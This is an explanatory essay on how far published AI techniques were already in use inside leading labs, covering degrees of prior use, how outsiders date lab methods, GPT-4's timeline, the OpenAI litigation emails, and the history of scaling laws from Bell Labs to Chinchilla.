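# How often published AI techniques were already in use inside leading labs

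## What does it mean for a lab to have a technique first?

Researchers regularly publish techniques for making artificial intelligence systems cheaper to train, more accurate, or stronger at mathematics or programming. The leading labs are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. The followers are some months or more behind, and include most makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The leading labs publish only part of what they do, so when a paper describes a new technique, one of them may already have been using it for a year. This raises the practical question of what such a paper changes and for whom.

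A well-known case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI had released a model of the same kind, o1-preview, the previous September without disclosing its method. Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play the release down. Outside the leading labs, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Fortune (2025) that he expected many groups to learn how to train reasoning models in the coming months. He later said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other labs' replication attempts suggested the recipe probably worked as described. The paper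 probably taught OpenAI little, but it gave other groups a method they had lacked.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer. The loss measures how far off the predictions are.

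Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a usual order. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then tunes it towards outputs that people prefer. For subjects such as mathematics and code, the developer then trains it using a program that checks whether the answer is right.

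That checking step is a form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to imitate existing examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces an attempt and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The method is attractive because judging an answer is often much easier than writing one.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It became popular as a prompting technique. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, which raised accuracy on a set of school word problems from 16% to 47% without retraining the model. Companies later began to train models to reason this way. In this kind of training, which produced R1, the model writes a chain of thought,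 a program checks the final answer, and the reward strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to a correct answer.

Training a model takes computation, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Because FLOP measure the arithmetic in a training run regardless of the chips used, researchers can also use them to compare techniques. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Amodei calls this a "compute multiplier" and writes that every frontier company regularly finds them, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes a 2, and very occasionally a 10. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million.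 He adds that both DeepSeek and the American companies own many more chips than their headline models needed, and that they use the extra chips largely for research. A lab has little reason to announce a gain of 1.2, so much of what this research finds presumably stays inside the lab.

### Four degrees of prior use

Prior use is a lab's use of a technique before someone else published it. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "the labs already had it", so it helps to distinguish four degrees. A lab knows a technique when someone there has thought of it or learned of it and seriously considered trying it. The lab has tested the technique once it has run small experiments with it. It has validated the technique at scale once it has shown that the technique works in a training run near the size of those for its main models. It has deployed the technique once a model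 that people outside the lab can use depends on it, even if they can't tell. A technique that works in a huge model the lab never releases has been validated at scale but not deployed.

A lab that has tested a technique may still be far from validating it. Trying every idea at full size would be too expensive, so labs test ideas on small models and rely on the results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* describes this as routine for the data teams at frontier companies, and shows that minor changes to the settings of the small run can reverse which training data looks better. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of how one team built a model, describes small trials with promising results that did not carry over. Problems found at full size can waste a lot of training, and the same team restarted a large run after a trillion tokens.

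Small tests can also understate a technique's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design that it displaced. To reach an easy target for the loss, the transformer needed roughly an eighth of the computation. For a harder target the advantage was 29-fold, and extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gave about 77-fold. (The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.) A lab that had tried the transformer only on tiny models would have seen that it helped but underestimated how much. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word position, brought gains of less than twofold and seemed to help about equally at every size they tried. A small test is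 a fair guide to techniques like these, but a lab doesn't know beforehand whether a technique's benefit will grow with scale.

A technique that gives a large gain over a plain baseline in a paper may add much less to a system that already contains a dozen other improvements. When the same researchers multiplied together the gains they had measured one at a time, they got 21.7, but the gain from combining the changes in one model was 7.9. A lab that already has a good system can therefore reasonably test a technique and leave it out.

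Labs can have the same technique to very different degrees. In an invented case, three leading labs come up with a new way of ordering training data within one year, and on 1 August a follower publishes the same technique with results from a large run.

| | Known | Tested | Validated at scale | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | January | February | November | December |
| Lab B | April | May | July | September |
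| Lab C | June | June | September | October |

Lab A had the idea first but deployed it last. Its February test showed too small a gain to pursue, and nobody returned to the notes until the paper came out in August. At publication, all three labs knew of the technique and had tested it, but only Lab B had seen it work at full scale, and none had deployed it. How much of the paper was new therefore depended on the lab. Lab B learned almost nothing from it, while Lab A learned the one fact that mattered, that the technique works on large models.

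The dates also depend on how broadly one describes the technique, and a broader description will generally turn up more prior use. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and scores each answer against the others. GRPO is adapted from PPO, an established algorithm, and takes less memory. OpenAI could have been training models by reinforcement learning on chains of thought for a long time without ever having used GRPO. A leading lab had the technique first if it is described as reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but perhaps none did if it is described as GRPO.

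### Idea, validation and publication

Being first with a technique can mean having the idea, making it work at scale, or publishing it. For reasoning in written steps, each meaning gives a different answer. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the idea back through a 2021 paper on "scratchpads" to 2017 work on arithmetic problems, although the 2022 paper on prompting gave it its usual name, "chain of thought". The release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that OpenAI had got reinforcement learning on such reasoning to work in a large model. OpenAI did not publish a recipe with the release, and DeepSeek published a detailed one four months later. Dating the technique by published recipes for models of this class would therefore put DeepSeek ahead of OpenAI, even though OpenAI built such a model first.

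Publication dates have become a worse guide to when a lab first had a technique. For about a decade, technology companies lured academics by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, Semafor reported, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reported for the Chinese science press on a count by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues. They searched for papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author at 317 privately held AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half of the companies had none. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose.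 It also excludes Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company. Even so, the lack of a paper from a lab is very weak evidence that the lab lacked the technique.

A leading lab can be first with a technique whether or not it keeps the technique secret. It may use the technique privately until outsiders find and publish it, as OpenAI did with o1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)*, a paper on whether smaller developers will catch up with the frontier, allows that a company could slow its followers considerably by stopping its innovations from spreading. Or the lab may publish the technique itself for others to adopt, as Google researchers did with the transformer in 2017. 许 quotes Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, who calls the transformer paper a classic cautionary tale, since Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid it for them.

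Both cases would count in a tally as "a leading lab had it first", but they mean nearly opposite things for the effect of publishing. If OpenAI already trains reasoning models, a later paper by outsiders does little for OpenAI. Google already had the transformer, but its paper gave the technique to other companies, which might otherwise have waited years for it. If a tally doesn't separate these two patterns, the transformer paper will count as evidence that publishing changes little, and publishing will look more harmless than it is.

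### What a paper changes

The quantity that matters for these questions is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a developer has a technique because of a paper than it would have had it without the paper. It is the difference between two dates, one of which nobody ever observes. It is specific to one paper and one developer. R1's paper may not have sped up OpenAI's access to a technique, even if it gave another developer that technique a year earlier.

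If a lab has already deployed a technique, a paper describing it gives that lab almost no acceleration. Weaker prior use, such as Lab A's neglected February test, doesn't guarantee this. The acceleration can also be small for a lab that had never used the technique, since it might have found the technique by itself a month later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession". They were writing about people who might misuse AI research, but the concept also applies to labs. A potential user can get the knowledge without the paper by discovering it independently, hearing it from other potential users, or reading it in another paper. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore that last route when deciding whether to publish, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. But an estimate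 of how much one paper changed the timetable should still account for a rival paper three months away.

A developer must also be able to use what it reads. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a publication most benefits those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it alone. R1 fits this fairly well. Amodei thought R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had its base model, V3, and that several companies could do the same if they started from a strong pre-trained model. The developers who stood to gain most were therefore those that had a strong base model but didn't know the training method. A group without such a model might still be unable to build anything comparable after reading the paper.

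Leading labs do not always have a technique first. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considered V3 the real innovation of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases, mainly for its engineering efficiency. He expected American labs to soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they had not already discovered. He did not say whether Anthropic had already discovered them, though he was in a position to know.

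## How can outsiders know what a lab was using?

Outsiders usually can't see what a lab is using, just as Amodei's readers couldn't tell what Anthropic already had. They have to infer a lab's methods from its publications, what its staff tell people and, occasionally, what comes out in court.

It helps to sort claims of prior use into three grades. A claim is "documented" if it rests on a dated record from close to the time or on something outsiders can inspect, such as a downloadable model. It is "reported by several sources" if at least two people with direct knowledge have told a journalist or researcher the same thing. It is "asserted by an interested party" if it rests on the word of someone who gains from being believed. A claim from a single anonymous source should also get this lowest grade, because readers can't tell what that person stands to gain.

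One document can contain claims of different grades. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed his chief executive about how far the company had fallen behind in AI. The email, which Fortune (2024) describes as heavily redacted, became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* quotes a passage on BERT, a language model that Google had built and published. Scott wrote that Microsoft had the template for the large version of BERT but still needed about six months to train it, because its infrastructure wasn't up to the task. He added that Google had had BERT for at least six months before that.

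The email is good evidence of Microsoft's own trouble but weaker evidence of Google's head start, because Scott was an executive at a competitor and his email helped make the case for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. He also didn't say in that passage when Microsoft had begun, so it is unclear how much of Google's six months came before Google published BERT.

### GPT-4 and the seven months before its release

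A product's release shows that the lab had the methods behind it by that date, but not how much earlier. The release of o1-preview, for instance, doesn't show whether OpenAI had been training such models for three months or two years. A technical report can narrow this down if the company gives dates for its work.

OpenAI disclosed when it finished training GPT-4, which it published in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long safety document published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had been testing and improving the model since it "finished training in August of 2022", about seven months before publication. OpenAI had a reason to stress this gap because it wanted to show that it had tested the model at length. But it also wrote that it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that same August, and more than 50 took part. They could have contradicted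 a false date, so the date counts as documented.

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 between the end of training in August and its release. It distinguished an early version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, which it had tuned further to be helpful and harmless and was still testing on 10 March 2023. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on this later work, partly using lessons from ChatGPT, which only came out in November 2022. It also described giving the model an extra reward for refusing forbidden requests, with GPT-4 itself judging the answers, which required OpenAI to already have some version of GPT-4. Pre-training therefore probably ended in August, and much of the post-training came afterwards.

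If an outside group published a pre-training technique in November 2022 and GPT-4 used it, OpenAI had validated the technique at scale at least two months before the paper, because GPT-4's pre-training ended in August. For a post-training technique, the August date would not show whether OpenAI had it before the paper, because OpenAI might have read the paper and added the technique over the winter.

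Outsiders have a good date for GPT-4's pre-training methods, but they mostly can't tell whether the model used a given technique. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data and was then trained on human preferences. It declined to describe the architecture, model size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford researchers later scored the model for a transparency index in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, and for one question about the data they could still only quote that refusal.

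OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss is a useful exception. OpenAI used a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources spent on training it. The formula was L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C is the computation. Since b is negative, the loss falls as computation grows, but never below c. OpenAI fitted the constants to smaller models, each of which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI wrote that it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results. The run ended in August 2022, so OpenAI was already using this method roughly one run's length before then. It hasn't disclosed how long the run took.

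Some of the engineering was older still. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its training system and had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first test run. Parts of what made GPT-4 possible were therefore working at large scale by about March 2022.

### Open weights, interviews and leaks

If a lab later releases an open-weight model, outsiders can examine its design and see, for example, whether it is a mixture-of-experts network, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This is strong evidence about that model but weaker evidence about the lab's earlier, closed models, because the files don't show when the lab adopted the design. The files also don't include the training recipe, and a lab may well keep its best ideas out of a model it gives away.

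Employees can fill in some of this history in interviews, but "we were already doing that" can mean anything from a conversation over lunch to a deployed product. The claim is much more useful if the speaker gives a date and describes the experiment. An account is also more believable if it is embarrassing, such as a researcher's admission that their lab overlooked an idea and learned it from an outside paper.

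Much of what people believe about GPT-4's architecture and about Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that surfaced in 2023, comes from leaks to the press. Several articles can go back to one source, so the number of people with direct knowledge matters more than the number of articles. For example, Business Insider first reported Scott's email, and Fortune and Engadget followed, but all three articles rely on one man's account of Google.

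### What the OpenAI emails date

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has made many of the company's early emails public, but most are little help in working out which techniques it was using. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by the journalist Field, lists exhibits that mainly concern OpenAI's founding, money, and who would control the company. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers the co-founder's time at OpenAI and Altman's firing. Litigants also choose emails that help their case, and OpenAI has published its own selection.

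A few of the messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* give dates for technical work, all of it from 2017 and 2018. On 20 July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's robot hand could now solve a Rubik's cube in simulation, and that the physical robot would do the same in September. But in December 2018 Altman was still listing the Rubik's cube among the demonstrations he hoped to release the following year. Sutskever had also promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August 2017, and that didn't happen. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that Altman expected to beat the video game Montezuma's Revenge shortly. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, OpenAI eventually made a breakthrough, but it was 2021 before a different team claimed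 to have cracked the game. Emails like these are decent evidence of what a lab had done by a certain day, but their predictions are unreliable.

In the July 2017 update, Sutskever also wrote that DeepMind had used an older version of OpenAI's PPO algorithm to train simulated figures to do parkour, and that DeepMind's own papers acknowledged this. This claim about a competitor is easier to trust than Scott's because DeepMind had little to gain from crediting a rival, and anyone can check the papers.

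The emails contain much less about language models. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and might have a good dialogue bot within a year. The next passage is blacked out, so any method he described there is still secret. The text resumes with what he hoped to do with "this unsupervised learning". None of these emails can be used to date the methods behind GPT-4 or o1.

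Emails between OpenAI's co-founders show how much researchers moved around. In January 2018 Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk a list of eight breakthroughs that practitioners admired. For four of them, the researcher he credited had since moved to OpenAI or Google. Musk had hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to Tesla the previous June. Researchers who move can take unpublished techniques with them, but the move doesn't reveal which techniques they took or whether the new employer used them. In the same email Brockman wrote that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, so even in its more open years the company's publications were an incomplete guide to its work.

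### Cases that nobody can count

Sutskever's missed deadlines are public only because of a lawsuit. Labs normally publicize their successes. A lab that drops a technique after a disappointing test has little reason to announce it, although it may have learned something useful about why the technique fails. When someone else later makes the technique work, the lab's staff have a reason to bring up the old experiment, because saying they already had the technique makes the lab look good to recruits and investors. Outsiders can rarely check such claims.

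A lab may prefer to keep a technique secret while it still provides an advantage, even if disclosing its use would earn the lab credit.

Missing evidence can badly distort a count. Suppose outsiders publish 50 techniques, and leading labs were already using 20 of them. Evidence of this prior use has come out in 8 cases, and in another 4 the labs have admitted that the technique was new to them. Outsiders don't know whether labs were already using the other 38. They would put the rate of prior use at 16% (8 of 50) if they counted the unknown cases as no prior use, and at 67% (8 of 12) if they left those cases out. The true figure is 40%, but they have no way of finding that out.

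Some techniques wouldn't be among the 50 because outsiders haven't published them and insiders haven't leaked them. Outsiders have no direct way to count these techniques, which affect how far ahead the labs are but not the share of published techniques that labs already had.

### Secrecy in late 2026

Outside evaluators working inside the labs could become better witnesses than employees, since they have less reason to claim that the company had a technique first. In September 2026 Anthropic named its first evaluator, and its chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies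 worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they had learned to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Another person told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with what a lab considers its intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

The companies' positions may have softened since. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details rather than approving whole reports, and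 that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Training methods are presumably among the details a lab would most want to cut, so readers might learn that the lab has a secret without learning what it is.

The labs have models that the public can't use. More than two dozen sources told Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The models' results partly document this claim. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

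But a stronger unreleased model does not prove that a lab has an unpublished technique. The only training method Mills names as a driver of the recent progress is reinforcement learning, which is well known in the field. A lab can build a stronger model by using familiar methods with more computation, better data, or harder practice problems. It can also combine many small improvements, only some of them secret.

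In the autumn of 2022, GPT-4 was unreleased but already stronger than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later reported that it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The base model did about as well as the tuned one on multiple-choice exam questions, so much of this ability was probably there by August. An employee who leaked that October that OpenAI had a far better model than any it had released would have been right. But the main methods OpenAI named in its report, the transformer, next-token prediction and human preference training, were already public, and outsiders could not have learned from the leak whether unpublished methods had helped as well.

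## Who first found the scaling laws?

OpenAI used a pattern that was already public to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. As developers make language models larger or train them on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve close to a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If doubling a million words of training data cuts the loss by 5%, doubling a billion words does too. The exponent sets how steep the curve is.

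OpenAI usually gets the credit because of a paper it published in January 2020. Researchers at Bell Labs, Baidu and MIT had already published parts of the result, and in 2022 DeepMind corrected the OpenAI paper's advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data.

### Bell Labs and Baidu

In 1993, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories could think of far more designs for digit-reading networks than they had computer time to train. Testing every design on a small sample and keeping the best is risky, because another design may improve faster as the data grows. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues instead trained a design on several intermediate amounts of data and extrapolated. They modelled its error on new examples as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The error on the training examples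 rises towards the same a, roughly as a − b/l^α. The difference between the two errors is therefore roughly 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent.

They tried the method on an enlarged version of LeNet, an early digit-reading network. From runs on part of the data, they predicted that the larger network, trained on all 60,000 digits, would make less than half as many errors as the original. The full run took about three weeks, and the measured error was close to the prediction. Across three tasks, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. The formula covered only the amount of data, so researchers could not use it to decide how large a network to build.

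In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, tested whether power laws also held for the deep networks then used in translation and speech. For each task, they trained models on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the model size that did best on each subset. The subsets spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size. The speech and image models ranged from about 90,000 to 193 million parameters, and the study used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

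The error followed a power law in every task, but the exponents differed a lot. The last column below is calculated from the exponents. If each curve continues, halving the error takes 2^(1/exponent) times as much data.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
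| Translation | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9 times |

Changing the network design shifted a curve up or down but barely changed its exponent. For word prediction, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so the data had to grow faster than the model. Hestness and colleagues suggested using such curves to decide when to collect more data and how much computing power to buy.

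### One formula for size and data

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together. They were academics, several of them at MIT. They used six image datasets and three text datasets, the largest of which had 100 million words, and their largest language model had 41 million parameters. They shrank the data by up to 32 times and the language models by up to 4,096 times. Their formula for the error added three terms: one that shrinks as the data grows, one that shrinks as the model grows, and a constant floor. They also included an adjustment for models too weak to beat guessing.

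For the 100-million-word collection, the exponents were 0.74 for data and 0.56 for model size. They aren't comparable with Baidu's much smaller exponents, because Baidu's power laws for the best models had no floor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted the formula to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the images, and used it to predict the error of the larger runs to within 4.5% on average.

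They also pointed out that the formula shows how to split a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Their exponents imply that the best model size grows as the 0.57 power of computation for the largest text collection, but as the 0.70 and 0.82 powers for the two smaller ones. Experiments this small couldn't determine the best split, but the method for estimating it was public by September 2019.

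*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, reported much larger experiments on transformers, with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for model size when data is plentiful, 0.095 for dataset size when the model is large enough, and 0.050 for computation when the developer allocates it well. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5% when data is plentiful. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

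Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computation, and the data only as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times more computation should therefore build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times more text. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this seems odd at first, since the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to model size. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping early because they had also measured how quickly models learn during training, and large models needed fewer steps to reach a given loss.

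In March 2022 a DeepMind team reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the same sum, but with an adjustment for guessing. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

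To use the formula on a fixed compute budget, a developer also needs to know how much compute a training run takes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 FLOP more per parameter, so training N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP in total. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula shows that the loss is lowest when α times the model penalty equals β times the data penalty, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

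With the fitted exponents, that power is 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, which estimated the best model size more directly from the training runs, gave 0.49 and 0.50. By any of these estimates, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times more computation should make both about 10 times larger.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this at full scale. DeepMind already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. The table shows the compute from C = 6ND and the loss from the loss formula for both models, calculated with less rounded constants.

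| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computation (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Model penalty (A/N^α) | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss, with E = 1.693 | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Gopher's data penalty is about four times its model penalty, so most of its possible improvement would come from more text. Chinchilla has a slightly larger model penalty and a much smaller data penalty. Their losses differ by only 0.05, but on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run, since it had a quarter of the parameters.

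Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The DeepMind team also ran a smaller, more closely controlled test. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law and about 2.9 billion under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better.

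### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their law for computation would eventually predict losses too low to reach with the small amount of data they recommended. They estimated that the problem would arise at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that it might mark the point where transformers had learned all they reliably could from text. In hindsight, it also suggested that they had recommended too little data.

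Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the model improves as the rate falls. OpenAI had used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for models of every size. A model measured partway through that schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends there, so short runs looked less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

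Two papers from June 2024 found that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into numbers the network can process. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters, but by Pearce and Song's fitted relation, they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. A model that grows 100-fold by OpenAI's count, from 1 million to 100 million parameters, therefore grows only about 21-fold in total. This made the best model size seem to grow faster than it really did in experiments on small models.

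Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs over OpenAI's range of model sizes, and counted parameters as OpenAI had. Depending on which estimate of the constants they used, the exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

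Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result on two datasets and then removed the three causes of its disagreement with DeepMind's. The first was that OpenAI had also left out the computation in the network's last layer. The second was the warmup, the opening phase of a run in which the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's standard warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after 1 billion tokens, before that warmup ends. The third was that the best optimiser settings change with the size of the model. After correcting for all three, they found excellent agreement with DeepMind's result.

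The DeepMind paper had a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed its data from the published graphs and found that the fitted formula didn't match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The paper's error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit gives 0.51 instead of 0.46, which agrees with the paper's other two methods. It also reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.047 to 0.026. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice held up under various changes.

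The formula is still an approximation, because it treats model size and data as separate penalties that add up. In *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show that its predictions are off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which restores a link between size and data that OpenAI's 2020 formula had and DeepMind's dropped. In most of their tests, this reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the scale of frontier training runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ a hundredfold between the two formulas. A leading lab with many large private runs could have found a correction like this earlier without telling anyone.

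### What the labs knew before publication

Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, traces the idea back to his time at Baidu. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he joined the company in late 2014 to work on speech recognition. The networks kept getting better as he made them larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer. He said he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense of the pattern.

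This story comes from Amodei, who has an interest in it because he runs a company built on scaling, but part of it is documented. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and others on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech system. That paper reported the error rate of a 68-million-parameter model trained on different amounts of data, and Hestness and colleagues interpreted the improvement as a power law. So by 2016 Baidu had tested the effect of data on at least one system and published the result.

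It is harder to say when OpenAI staff became convinced that scaling would work for language. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he came to this view between 2014 and 2017, and that the results from GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, persuaded him that language was the right area. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he either saw early results or misremembered the year. In an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, he instead said that GPT-2, in 2019, gave him confidence. He may have believed it at first and become confident later, but the two accounts are at least two years apart. He also said that his colleague Ilya Sutskever might have been the first to hold this view.

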